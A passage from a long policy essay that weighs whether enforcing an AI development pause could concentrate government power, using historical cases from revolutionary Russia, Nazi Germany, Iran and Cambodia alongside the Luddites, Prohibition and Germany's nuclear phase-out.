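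People evading a pause can read published research too. Carlsmith fears that any methods shared under a treaty would immediately speed up secret projects and so shorten the time a pause could last. Open research protects against a monopoly but makes a halt harder to enforce, so any rule on publication must trade one against the other. Publishing what the enforcers do would undermine a pause much less, because an agency could report how many sites it searched, on what grounds and what it found without teaching anyone to train a model.

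A government might also adopt the plan but drop the parts that limit its own power. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that a well-implemented version would probably avoid both loss of control and concentrated power. Alexander is less confident. The plan bans new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and relies on shared research to keep power spread out. He warns that a less idealistic government could pass the ban without the sharing. Legislators could make the ban lapse if the sharing requirement does, but a later majority could repeal that clause.

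### Courts

Courts can stop an executive even in wartime. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he gave the mills back.

Courts do much worse when the government acts in secret. In 2006 the court that oversees American intelligence surveillance approved the bulk collection of telephone records after hearing only the government's side. The public learned of the programme from a leak in 2013, and an ordinary appeals court found it unlawful in 2015. A researcher under secret surveillance, unlike a laboratory that loses its licence, will not know that there is anything to appeal against. Judges may also defer to officials on national security, as an appeals court did when it upheld one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic.

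### No exemption for the armed forces

Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety rules. The European Union's AI Act already excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A similar exemption in a pause law would add to the risk of a coup.

Removing the exemption on paper is easy, but someone has to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bound armies as well as civilians, but it had no effective means of verification, and Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. A security service would be well placed to hide some of the remaining 1.5 per cent.

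An international agreement has an advantage over a national law in policing armies, because a rival government has a much stronger reason to look hard for violations than the army's own government does. Carlsmith's preference for domestic regulation makes sense for companies, but an international agreement may be better for armies.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Buterin would start with liability rules that let victims sue the users, suppliers or developers of an AI system that harmed them. If he became convinced that these rules were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a trusted component that lets them run only if they receive a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures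 would work for every chip, so the bodies could not authorise one machine without authorising all.

This would limit the enforcers more tightly than most legal rules could. They could not switch off a critic's computers while leaving a friend's running, and they could sign without knowing what anyone was computing. Consumer laptops would not contain the component. The planned length is also realistic, because on Epoch AI's central estimate better methods would take just over two years to make up for a 90 per cent cut in computing power.

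Under the all-or-nothing rule, any of the three bodies could stop the world's data centres by refusing to sign, so a state that controlled one of them could extort concessions from every other country by threatening a shutdown. A lost key or a budget dispute could also cause a shutdown by accident. Requiring only two signatures would reduce this danger, but two bodies could then overrule a third that had good reason to stop. As hospitals and banks come to depend on AI, the bodies might also keep signing despite a real danger because a shutdown would do so much immediate harm.

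Chips already in use would also lack the component. A country with its own chip factories could leave it out of the chips it makes for its army, so even this design needs inspectors.

### Would the limits last, and would they come in time?

Sceptics can object that no such limits would survive an emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and legislators frightened by an AI disaster might remove every safeguard just as quickly. The objection is strongest against limits that depend on officials resisting pressure, such as independent boards. An expiry date is more likely to last, because the power ends unless someone extends it, and by then the panic may have passed.

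Limits on government power may also weaken as AI replaces workers. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, note that in the Plan A scenario only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Although Plan A slows AI down, it would still leave few workers able to strike against a government that ignored those limits.

People who expect superintelligence soon have the opposite complaint, that restraints will come too late if they must wait for good institutions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, took effect more than four years after countries began signing it. Alexander replies that Plan A does not expect politicians to take it seriously until 2028 or 2029, and that governments can take low-risk, reversible steps before then. If the shortest forecasts for superintelligence are right, 2028 or 2029 may be too late.

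But governments are already restraining AI without most of these limits. Alexander reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration made chipmakers verify the identities of their customers and their customers' customers. It later lifted a temporary ban on Anthropic's Claude Fable only after the company promised more safeguards against hacking and terrorism. He describes the arrangement for such models as informal and still changing. A company that depends on officials' goodwill has little protection from a vindictive government, so writing these powers into law could make them safer without expanding them.

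Some limits require neither new technology nor a treaty with China. Congress could put an expiry date, public reports on inspections and a right of appeal into the first AI licensing law it passes. Such a law would do little to expose a secret military programme.

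## How broad movements ended in dictatorship

Legal limits on power depend on courts and parliaments that can enforce them. In Russia, Germany, Iran and Cambodia, small factions destroyed those institutions or found them already in ruins. Most of the people who helped them had wanted ordinary things, such as peace, land, work or the end of a hated monarchy. Historians can show when each faction took control and what made it possible.

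### Russia, 1917 to 1918

By early 1917 well over a million Russian soldiers had died in the First World War, and the peasants, who made up most of the population, wanted the landowners' estates. In March, protests over bread in the capital, Petrograd, grew into a general strike. The garrison joined the strikers and the Tsar abdicated. Liberals, soon joined by moderate socialists, formed a Provisional Government. The Bolsheviks, the communist party led by Vladimir Lenin, had perhaps 24,000 members.

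The new government kept fighting the war. It told peasants to wait for land until an elected Constituent Assembly could decide the matter, then postponed the election. Lenin promised immediate peace and land. In September the army's commander, Lavr Kornilov, sent troops towards Petrograd. The prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, feared a coup and let the Bolsheviks help arm workers to defend the city. The workers kept the guns, and on 7 November Bolshevik forces seized the capital.

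The election began less than three weeks later, and about 46 million people voted. The Socialist Revolutionaries, the main peasant party, won 38 per cent of the vote and 324 of the 767 seats, and their Ukrainian sister party won another 110. The Bolsheviks won 23 per cent and 183 seats. Accounts of the results still conflict, but the Bolsheviks were clearly a minority. However, they had strong support in strategically useful places. The historian Oliver Radkey, who pieced the returns together, found that they took nearly half the vote in Petrograd and Moscow and most of the soldiers' votes on the two fronts closest to those cities.

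The assembly met on 18 January 1918, a few hours after troops had fired on a crowd marching in its support. It refused to accept the authority of Lenin's government. Before dawn the next day, the commander of the guard told the chairman to end the session because his men were tired, and the government dissolved the assembly later that day. Few peasants defended it, since a Bolshevik decree had already let them take the land. By then the Bolsheviks had also banned the main liberal party and set up a secret police. A breakaway group of Socialist Revolutionaries had joined Lenin's government in December, but the Bolsheviks crushed them in July.

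### Germany, 1930 to 1933

Germany fits the idea of a captured movement least well, because the Nazi party was openly hostile to democracy from the start. Many of its voters were more worried about the Depression. In early 1932, Germany had about six million registered unemployed, close to a third of the workforce.

| Reichstag election | Nazi share of the vote | Nazi seats |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 of 491 |
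| September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 of 577 |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 of 608 |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 of 584 |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 288 of 647 |

Conservatives put the Nazis in power. The party had lost two million votes between July and November 1932, and it never won a majority, even in March 1933, when it already controlled the police. Parliament had been deadlocked since 1930, so President Paul von Hindenburg governed by emergency decree. In 1932 parliament passed five laws, while he issued some sixty decrees. Franz von Papen, a conservative former chancellor, wanted to use Hitler's mass following to support an authoritarian government run by men like himself. On 30 January 1933 Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, with Papen as his deputy and only two other Nazis in the cabinet. Papen boasted that he and his allies would have pushed Hitler into a corner within two months.

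But those two Nazis had authority over much of the police. One of them, Hermann Göring, enrolled about 50,000 stormtroopers and other nationalists as auxiliary policemen. After a fire destroyed the Reichstag chamber on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending freedom of speech, freedom of assembly and protection against arbitrary arrest, and the police arrested thousands of communists. On 23 March the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws on its own, including laws that broke the constitution. The communist deputies were in prison or in hiding, stormtroopers lined the hall, and the Catholic Centre Party voted in favour after Hitler promised to respect the Church. Only the Social Democrats voted against. By mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party.

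The Enabling Act was due to expire after four years, but a Reichstag made up of Nazis and their guests renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939. An expiry date offers no protection once the government can choose the legislators who vote on renewal.

None of this was inevitable. In *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*, the historian Henry Ashby Turner puts much of the blame on the miscalculations of a few men in January 1933, when the Nazi party was short of money and losing voters.

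### Iran, 1978 to 1983

Of the four movements, Iran's was the broadest and most peaceful. Liberals wanted the Shah to obey the constitution. Leftists wanted to end his alliance with the United States, merchants resented his interference in the bazaars, and clerics objected to his secular policies. Nearly everyone hated his secret police. The sociologist Charles Kurzman estimates that more than a tenth of the population marched on 10 and 11 December 1978, a far higher share than in most revolutions.

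The movement's figurehead was Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who had spent fourteen years in exile and told foreign reporters that he did not intend to govern personally. He returned on 1 February 1979, and ten days later the army declared itself neutral. Khomeini made Mehdi Bazargan, a devout liberal, prime minister. But clerics and their allies controlled the revolutionary courts, the neighbourhood committees and soon the new Revolutionary Guards, and Bazargan complained that others held the real power.

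In March, voters could say yes or no to an "Islamic republic" that nobody had yet defined. Officially, 98 per cent said yes. The first draft of the constitution gave clerics no supreme authority, and Khomeini was willing to accept it with small changes. According to the historian Shaul Bakhash, secular and liberal politicians insisted that an elected assembly revise the text. Clerics won most of the assembly's 73 seats and added to it a supreme religious leader who would stand above the elected government.

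The clerics then removed their partners one by one. In November 1979 students seized the American embassy with Khomeini's approval, and Bazargan resigned two days later. Much of the left was pleased to see him go. Abolhassan Banisadr won the presidency in January 1980 with about three-quarters of the vote, but parliament removed him in June 1981. The Mojahedin, an armed group of Islamic leftists, demonstrated in his support, and a week later a bomb killed more than seventy members of the ruling party. The historian Ervand Abrahamian counts over 8,000 executions of opponents in the following four years. Iran's communist party, Tudeh, supported Khomeini throughout, and in 1983 the government arrested its leaders and banned it.

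Iraq's invasion in September 1980 let the clerics treat dissent as treason and gave them a reason to expand the Guards. The constitution was already in force by then, so they had already won the most important contest.

### Cambodia, 1975 to 1979

In 1970 General Lon Nol overthrew Prince Norodom Sihanouk, whom many peasants revered. From exile in Beijing, Sihanouk allied himself with the Khmer Rouge, the communist guerrillas his government had hunted, and called on Cambodians by radio to join them. He predicted that the Khmer Rouge would spit him out like a cherry stone when they no longer needed him. Many recruits thought they were fighting for the prince. The historian Ben Kiernan has shown that others joined after American bombing hit their villages. By 1975 the Khmer Rouge had grown from a few thousand fighters to perhaps 60,000.

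The Khmer Rouge took the capital, Phnom Penh, on 17 April 1975. About two million people were living there, many of them refugees. Within days, the soldiers drove nearly all of them, including hospital patients, into the countryside, telling them that American bombers were coming and that they could soon return. The regime abolished money, markets and private property, suppressed religion, and closed most schools and hospitals. It confined Sihanouk to his palace. About 1.7 million people, around a fifth of the population, died of execution, hunger, disease and overwork before Vietnam's army drove the regime out in January 1979.

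Cambodia is poor evidence of what happens when enemies of modern technology take power. No popular movement had asked anyone to empty the cities. The leaders kept their plans secret and did not publicly admit until 1977 that a communist party ran the country. They also did not oppose machines. Their 1976 economic plan aimed to triple rice yields and sell the surplus abroad to pay for farm machinery and factories. They preached self-reliance and distrusted trained experts and city life, but they depended heavily on Chinese aid and technicians.

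### What the four cases share

| | Russia | Germany | Iran | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **War or collapse of the state** | Defeats at the front, mutiny in the capital | Depression and a deadlocked parliament, but no war | Strikes and an army that gave up, later an invasion | Civil war and foreign bombing |
| **Disciplined armed faction** | Armed workers and friendly regiments | About 400,000 stormtroopers | Revolutionary Guards and local committees | A guerrilla army |
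| **Partners who thought they could use it** | Kerensky, against Kornilov | Papen and other conservatives | Liberals and most of the left | Sihanouk, against Lon Nol |
| **Courts and parliament** | No elected parliament until after the coup | Bypassed by decree since 1930 | Weak after decades of royal rule | Powerless in a collapsing republic |

State weakness seems to have mattered most, because the same factions had failed when the state was stronger. Hitler already had stormtroopers when he tried to seize power in Munich in November 1923, but the Bavarian police opened fire and his march collapsed within minutes. In July 1917, armed demonstrators who wanted the Bolsheviks to take over filled the streets of Petrograd, but troops loyal to the government arrived and Lenin fled to Finland. When the Bolsheviks seized power four months later, the government could find hardly anyone to defend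 it.

Partners who think they can use a faction are a much weaker warning sign, because almost every political coalition contains people who expect to outwit their allies, and many of those coalitions end in no more than a disagreement.

### Countries that had the same conditions and escaped

A list of dictatorships can show what they had in common, but not how often those conditions lead to dictatorship, because it leaves out the countries that came close but stayed democratic.

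In April 1974, officers tired of Portugal's colonial wars overthrew its dictatorship. A disciplined communist party and radical army units soon gained great influence. As in Russia, voters elected a constituent assembly in the middle of a revolution, and the radicals could not control it. The communists won only about 12.5 per cent of the vote. In November 1975 building workers besieged the assembly, and two weeks later radical soldiers rebelled. Unlike in Russia, enough soldiers were willing to defend the assembly, and moderate officers put the revolt down. Portugal had a democratic constitution by the following April.

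Finland's conservatives also helped a mass movement, but unlike Papen in Germany, they turned against it while they still controlled the army. The Lapua Movement, an anti-communist movement that began in 1929, kidnapped left-wing politicians and drove them over the Soviet border. Conservatives found it useful and gave it the anti-communist laws it wanted. When its supporters took up arms in 1932 to force out the government, President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, who owed his election partly to them, ordered them by radio to go home. Most of them obeyed, and the government banned the movement.

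### What usually follows a mass campaign

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared campaigns across many countries and found that nonviolent ones reached their goals more often than violent ones. It also found that five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, 57 per cent of countries were democracies, compared with fewer than 6 per cent after a successful violent one.

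So 43 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns did not lead to a lasting democracy within that time. Iran's is one of them, and Chenoweth and Stephan count it as a success because the Shah fell. But most of these countries were already dictatorships, so in many of the failures one unfree government replaced another. The 43 per cent figure is therefore not the chance that a peaceful campaign in a democracy will end in tyranny.

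Bayer, Bethke and Lambach (2016), in *The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance*, studied how long new democracies last. According to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative, they followed 112 democracies that replaced autocracies between 1955 and 2006 and found that a nonviolent campaign during the transition cut the risk of a later breakdown by more than half. The median democracy survived 47 years after a nonviolent campaign and five years after a violent one.

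The risk figure is more informative than the medians. If the yearly risk of breakdown is constant, halving it only doubles a democracy's expected life, which can't explain a ninefold gap between the medians. The medians compare peaceful transitions only with violent ones, and probably also reflect other differences between the countries, such as wealth. The study covered only 51 years, so few democracies could have been observed for as long as 47 years. It also left out every revolution that never produced a democracy, including Iran's. Bayer and colleagues argue that a peaceful movement's ways of organising carry over into the new state. But people may also choose violence where the old regime is most brutal, and that brutality would make a stable democracy less likely whatever they did.

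According to Contexts' *Nonviolent Protests and the Formation of Democracies*, the sociologist Ali Kadivar studied 112 new democracies in 80 countries between 1960 and 2010 and found that the longer an unarmed campaign had lasted, the longer the democracy survived. He argues that a long struggle forces people to build organisations, which supply leaders for the new government and can restrain it. Iran's revolution took little more than a year, and when it ended the mosques were the best organised network in the country. In South Africa, unions and civic groups had been organising for well over a decade before the first free election in 1994.

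*The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* compares the army's role in 36 nonviolent revolts that brought down governments after 1945 with the level of democracy five and ten years later. The larger and more open the army's part in the revolt, the less democratic the result tended to be. The measures are crude by the study's own account, and Portugal is an exception, since its army started the revolution but democracy followed.

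More recent evidence is less encouraging for protesters. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, and only 8 per cent of violent ones. She thought recent movements were smaller, relied too much on street protests and online organising, and were more likely to have a violent fringe. New democracies that grow out of peaceful campaigns tend to have greater freedom of speech and association. But a peaceful start does not clearly help them reach their first peaceful handover of power between parties, although it seems to help with the second.

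These studies all cover attempts to overthrow a government or change a regime. Their clearest lesson for other movements is that violence is associated with worse political outcomes, even when the violent side wins.

### Ideological fanaticism

Another explanation for these disasters is what the winners believed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (David Althaus and co-authors, 2026) defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and are willing to use any means, including brutal violence. Each trait is a matter of degree, and the most dangerous people have a lot of all three. Strong moral conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. The paper's example is Martin Luther King, who held radical views for his time but listened to evidence, sought allies of other races and rejected violence.

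They compiled 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. They judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst episodes, which together account for 68 per cent of the 266 million deaths. In their wider data on mass violence since 1800, fanatical actors were responsible for 69 per cent of deaths and democracies for less than 3 per cent. They also argue that fanaticism usually comes before totalitarian rule and helps to create it. Hitler, Lenin and Mao all had the three traits years before they took power.

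The authors made these classifications themselves, knowing how each case ended, and they say they are not historians. They counted only intentional killing, so the figures leave out famines they judged accidental. They also started from atrocities and looked for fanatics, which repeats the problem of choosing cases by their outcome. They estimate very roughly, mainly from surveys about support for violence, that between 500 million and a billion people alive today could count as fanatics. Hardly any of them will ever take part in an atrocity. Fanatical belief is apparently common, so it explains little unless something else gives believers power.

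One reader of the essay raised a related objection, that ideology often just accompanies a conquest that would have happened anyway, and that the real danger is an imbalance of power. The reader's examples were the Mongols, who slaughtered enormous numbers of people mainly to build an empire, and European colonisers, who were able to conquer other continents because they were much better armed. The reply was that the values of the powerful must matter too, because there were fairly few wars between states from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had an overwhelming advantage. Both explanations apply to the four revolutions. The factions were able to take power because everyone else was weak, and their beliefs help to explain what they did with it.

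Critics of the claim that fanaticism causes mass killing also point to killings that liberal states encouraged. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies, with American support, killed between 500,000 and a million people as suspected communists. Defenders answer that extreme anti-communism was also a form of fanaticism. That may be true, but if an ideology counts as fanatical because it kills on this scale, the claim becomes partly true by definition.

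The definition is still useful for judging a movement before it acts. Some campaigners against AI are close to certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, and a few call its developers traitors. Very few think that stopping those developers would justify any means, and the main organisations reject violence. A group that began to show all three traits would be equally alarming whether it wanted to ban AI or build it.

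### Which conditions hold in the countries that lead in AI

The United States has not lost a major war on its own soil or seen its government collapse, and no group that opposes AI has an armed wing. The country's wealth probably helps protect its democracy too. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy broke down in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975, which was roughly $18,000 in today's money. The United States is several times richer than that. But wealth is less of a guarantee than it once seemed, since Hungary and Turkey were both above that level when elected leaders weakened their courts and newspapers.

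American institutions have shown some weakness. On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Trump, some of them from organised militant groups, broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. Congress confirmed it that night. When Trump returned to office four years later, he granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the attack, which gives future attackers less reason to fear punishment. Opposition to AI did not cause this weakness, and a leader who wanted to exploit it could use many other issues.

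The United States has plenty of people who think they can use a dangerous ally, including politicians who hope to benefit politically from anger at AI. Technology executives who support a leader because they expect to influence him may be closer to Papen, since they have more to offer.

The conditions for capturing a mass movement mostly no longer exist in China. The Communist Party won power in 1949 after a Japanese invasion and a long civil war, and it does not allow independent mass movements. The danger there is that an AI treaty would give more inspection powers to a government that no court can restrain.

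War is the condition most likely to change. In what they call a crude analysis, Althaus and co-authors estimate that more than 70 per cent of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or as a direct result of them. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, would put both leading AI powers under that kind of strain. Germany became a dictatorship in peacetime, but it took a slump that put almost a third of workers out of a job. No leading AI country has unemployment near that level, and the two sides disagree about whether AI itself could cause such a slump.

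### From revolutions to single-issue campaigns

A revolution removes a government, and somebody has to replace it. A campaign for a pause asks the existing government to pass a law, and if it wins, the same courts, army and opposition parties remain in place. The clerics who took over Iran's revolution gained a country whose army had just stopped fighting. Someone who took over PauseAI would gain volunteers, a mailing list and a well-known demand. They would still have to take control of the state, which is the hardest step, and nothing in an ordinary campaign makes it easy.

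The closest parallel is probably the German Enabling Act of 1933. A frightened legislature could pass an emergency law on AI that lets the executive make its own rules, decide whom they cover and extend them. Such a law could be dangerous even if everyone who campaigned for it were a committed democrat. The circumstances would still be very different from those in Germany, where the government could arrest its opponents before the vote.

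Most Russian peasants had voted for other parties, yet they let the Bolsheviks close the Constituent Assembly because they already had the land. People who care about one issue above all may likewise tolerate a great deal from a government that delivers what they want. If a president froze AI by decree and then ignored a court ruling against him, some campaigners would be tempted not to object, particularly those who believe the freeze is keeping everyone alive.

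Iran's leftists did not object when the clerics forced out the liberals, and they had few allies left when the clerics turned on them. Supporters of an AI freeze who saw a government abuse its new powers could object with far less risk than an Iranian leftist in 1981, because they would still have courts and elections.

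## What campaigns against technologies and alcohol led to

The movement against AI is more like past campaigns to stop a machine or a product than like a revolution. English textile workers and farm labourers tried to stop machines that threatened their jobs, and mostly failed. American opponents of alcohol and German opponents of nuclear power won national bans. None of these campaigns ended in dictatorship, but the English government used its harshest powers against the workers, and the American government used new police powers to enforce the ban on alcohol.

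### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North and took their name from an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) shows that they wanted different things in different places. Nottinghamshire knitters wanted their old rates of pay and an end to cheap stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth. They smashed the wide frames used for this work and mostly left ordinary frames alone. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with hand shears, wanted to remove the shearing frames that would destroy their trade. Lancashire and Cheshire weavers attacked factories that used steam-powered looms, in districts where crowds were also rioting over food prices.

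Machine-breaking won some concessions. In March 1811 the merchants who employed the Nottingham knitters recommended returning to the old prices, which seem to have held for the summer. They offered better rates again in November, but many employers ignored the deal and the attacks resumed. In Yorkshire, most of the small workshops with shearing frames had taken them down or lost them by April 1812. One Lancashire firm gave up its power looms after rioters burned down the owner's house.

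The owners of the large Yorkshire mills resisted the Luddites. When Luddites attacked William Cartwright's fortified mill at Rawfolds, he and some soldiers fatally wounded two of the attackers. Some Luddites then tried to kill the mill owners. They shot at Cartwright and missed, but nine days later they killed another manufacturer, William Horsfall.

The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. Courts could already send frame-breakers to a penal colony for up to fourteen years, and in March 1812 Parliament made the offence punishable by death. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that informers would not come forward if their evidence could get somebody hanged, and Randall judges that the law did little to help prosecutors. But the extra troops and the threat of hanging brought an uneasy quiet to the East Midlands. In January 1813 the authorities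 hanged seventeen men at York, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Scattered attacks continued until 1816.

The knitters also tried lawful politics. Within days they collected more than 10,000 signatures for a petition asking Parliament to regulate their trade. But someone had recently tried to murder an employer, and the continuing disorder helped opponents of the bill, which the House of Lords rejected.

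As the croppers ran out of options, some joined radicals who wanted a political revolution. Randall notes that this made the movement easier to infiltrate. A spy among the croppers had to prove he could finish cloth, but he could join the wider conspiracy by swearing an oath.

### The Swing riots of 1830

In 1830 farm labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines, burned barns, and demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief. They signed threatening letters with the name of another imaginary leader, Captain Swing. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

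Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the Machines* (2020) tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They located machines using farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a known machine and 13.6 per cent in the others. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, so the study also compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, although they had not had more unrest before 1830.

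The soil method gives an estimate of about 6.5 extra riots per machine, which is hard to take literally because the average parish had 0.3 riots. Caprettini and Voth could find only a fraction of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If that ratio held everywhere, each machine in the data represents about nine real ones, and the estimated effect of a single machine falls to roughly 0.7 riots.

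The link between machines and riots also depended on labourers' other options. It was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where people could look for other work, and it was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons are only suggestive, but they imply that new jobs for displaced workers may prevent more unrest than policing does.

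Soldiers put down the riots, and special courts tried 992 cases. *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?* (Griffin, 2009) reports that judges sentenced 227 people to death, and that the authorities hanged five of them, transported 359 people to Australia and jailed 254. *Swing riots* (Beckett) counts 19 executions nationwide. Griffin finds that the trials did not end the protests in the south-east. Labourers almost stopped breaking machines, but in 1831 they set far more fires than in any year before the riots, and the protests did not fade until 1833. Open protest also continued and was more common in 1831 than earlier historians had thought.

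The rioters may have delayed the spread of machines. A 2017 working paper from the same research, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. The published article does not repeat this claim.

If anything, the riots helped to make Britain more democratic. According to the University of Warwick's *Captain Swing*, the Whig government that took office in November 1830 punished the rioters severely but was also willing to press for political reform, which gave it wider public support. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. Parliament extended the vote in 1832.

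Few of the Luddites or Swing rioters could vote, and trade unions were illegal until 1824. Opponents of AI in today's democracies have many more lawful ways to pressure their governments, which would find it much harder to treat a whole movement as rebels. The English cases are a more relevant warning for countries where people cannot vote out the government or organise freely.

### American Prohibition

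The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893, campaigned only against alcohol. It supported any candidate of either main party who would vote for a ban, even if he drank himself. Anti-German feeling during the First World War helped its cause, because many brewers were of German descent. Congress approved a constitutional amendment in December 1917, and enough states had ratified it by January 1919. A year later it became illegal to make, sell or transport alcoholic drinks, though not to drink them.

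The League won through ordinary democratic politics, but some of the ban's supporters got a stricter ban than they expected. The amendment covered "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and many people assumed they could keep beer and light wine. Congress then passed the Volstead Act, which banned almost anything stronger than 0.5 per cent alcohol. Supporters of an AI pause could also get a broader pause than they expected if they leave legislators to decide later which systems it covers.

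Federal policing grew greatly under Prohibition. The government started with only about 1,500 agents nationwide, but the number of federal convicts rose from about 4,000 in 1914 to more than 26,000 in 1932, partly because of new drug laws. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed police to search cars without a warrant if they had good reason to suspect a crime. Three years later it allowed federal agents to tap telephones without a warrant. Officials also made manufacturers add poison to industrial alcohol, and strengthened the formula when bootleggers found ways to remove the poison. Some estimates put deaths from the poison at 10,000, but nobody kept a reliable count.

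The worst political abuse came from volunteers who enforced Prohibition. The Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist organisation also hostile to Catholics and immigrants, had several million members at its height in the 1920s, and many of them enforced Prohibition unofficially. In December 1923, federal agents in Williamson County, Illinois, deputised hundreds of men, many of them Klansmen, who raided bars and the homes of Italian immigrants. About twenty people died in the feud that followed. The historian Lisa McGirr argues that Prohibition gave the Klan a respectable reason to attack people it already hated.

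The historian Thomas Pegram found that the Klan and the League cooperated in some places but remained separate organisations. The Klan took over part of the enforcement after the League had won. As long as an AI pause applied only to large data centres, it would give vigilantes less to do, because they could not enforce it by raiding their neighbours.

Prohibition also damaged representative government. After the 1920 census, Congress failed for the only time in its history to redistribute seats in the House of Representatives, partly because rural members, many of whom supported the ban, did not want to give seats to the cities. But elections continued, and voters eventually used them to end the ban. The Depression made the lost taxes and jobs harder to defend, and Franklin Roosevelt promised repeal in 1932. The states ratified an amendment repealing the ban in December 1933, less than fourteen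 years after it took effect.

The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimate that drinking first fell to about 30 per cent of its level before the ban, then recovered to between 60 and 70 per cent.

Repealing a constitutional amendment takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so Prohibition was about as hard to repeal as an American law can be. Its repeal is evidence that a democracy could undo a ban on AI. But some of the police powers outlasted the ban. The ruling on telephone taps stood until 1967, and American police can still search cars without a warrant.

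### German nuclear power

In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, and the owners never built it. Later protests were larger and sometimes violent. In 1981 officials banned demonstrations over a wide area around another site, at Brokdorf, but tens of thousands of people came. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1985 that such a broad ban violated the freedom of assembly. The Revolutionary Cells, a far-left group on the movement's violent fringe, claimed responsibility for killing Heinz-Herbert Karry, a state minister who had supported nuclear projects.

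Most campaigners worked through elections, and many helped to found the Green party in 1980. In 1998 the party joined a national government led by the Social Democrats, which agreed with the electricity companies to close each reactor after about 32 years. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. It shut the oldest reactors for what it said would be three months and never let them restart. Parliament then voted by 513 to 79 to close all the others by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension.

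All of this happened without a police state. The companies obeyed and went to court. Judges ruled that the three-month shutdown of one plant had been unlawful. In a separate dispute over the final closures, the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion. The Greens remained an ordinary democratic party that could lose elections.

The phase-out may still have killed many more people than the English hangings did. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations to estimate how Germany would have produced its electricity if it had kept open the reactors it closed after 2011. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost output. In a 2019 version of their study, they put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. In the version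 published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, with deaths still accounting for most of the cost.

People disagree about such figures partly because they assign different monetary values to each death. It is harder to determine what mix of power Germany would have used if it had kept its reactors. Renewable output grew by more than the reactors had ever produced, and by 2023 coal power had fallen to about half its 2011 level. Supporters of the phase-out conclude that renewables replaced the reactors. Critics reply that coal would have fallen faster if the reactors had stayed open. The critics are right if Germany would still have built as many wind and solar farms. But the Greens promoted renewables and the phase-out together, so keeping the reactors might have weakened support for renewables.

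Estimates for overall German energy policy are even less certain. The engineer Jan Emblemsvåg calculated that Germany spent €696 billion on its energy transition between 2002 and 2022, and that it could have cut emissions further for about half as much by keeping its reactors and building more. His total adds the cost of building renewable power to the subsidies that paid for much of it, so it probably counts some money twice. He also assumes that Germany could have built new reactors on time and at a reasonable price, which France, Finland and Britain have struggled to do.

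By the time Germany's last reactors closed, public opinion had turned against the closure, and 59 per cent of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought it was wrong. But the companies had planned for years to dismantle the plants and showed little interest in restarting them. Even without coercion, a ban can therefore become very hard to reverse once the people and equipment needed to resume are gone.

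### Do temporary halts become permanent?

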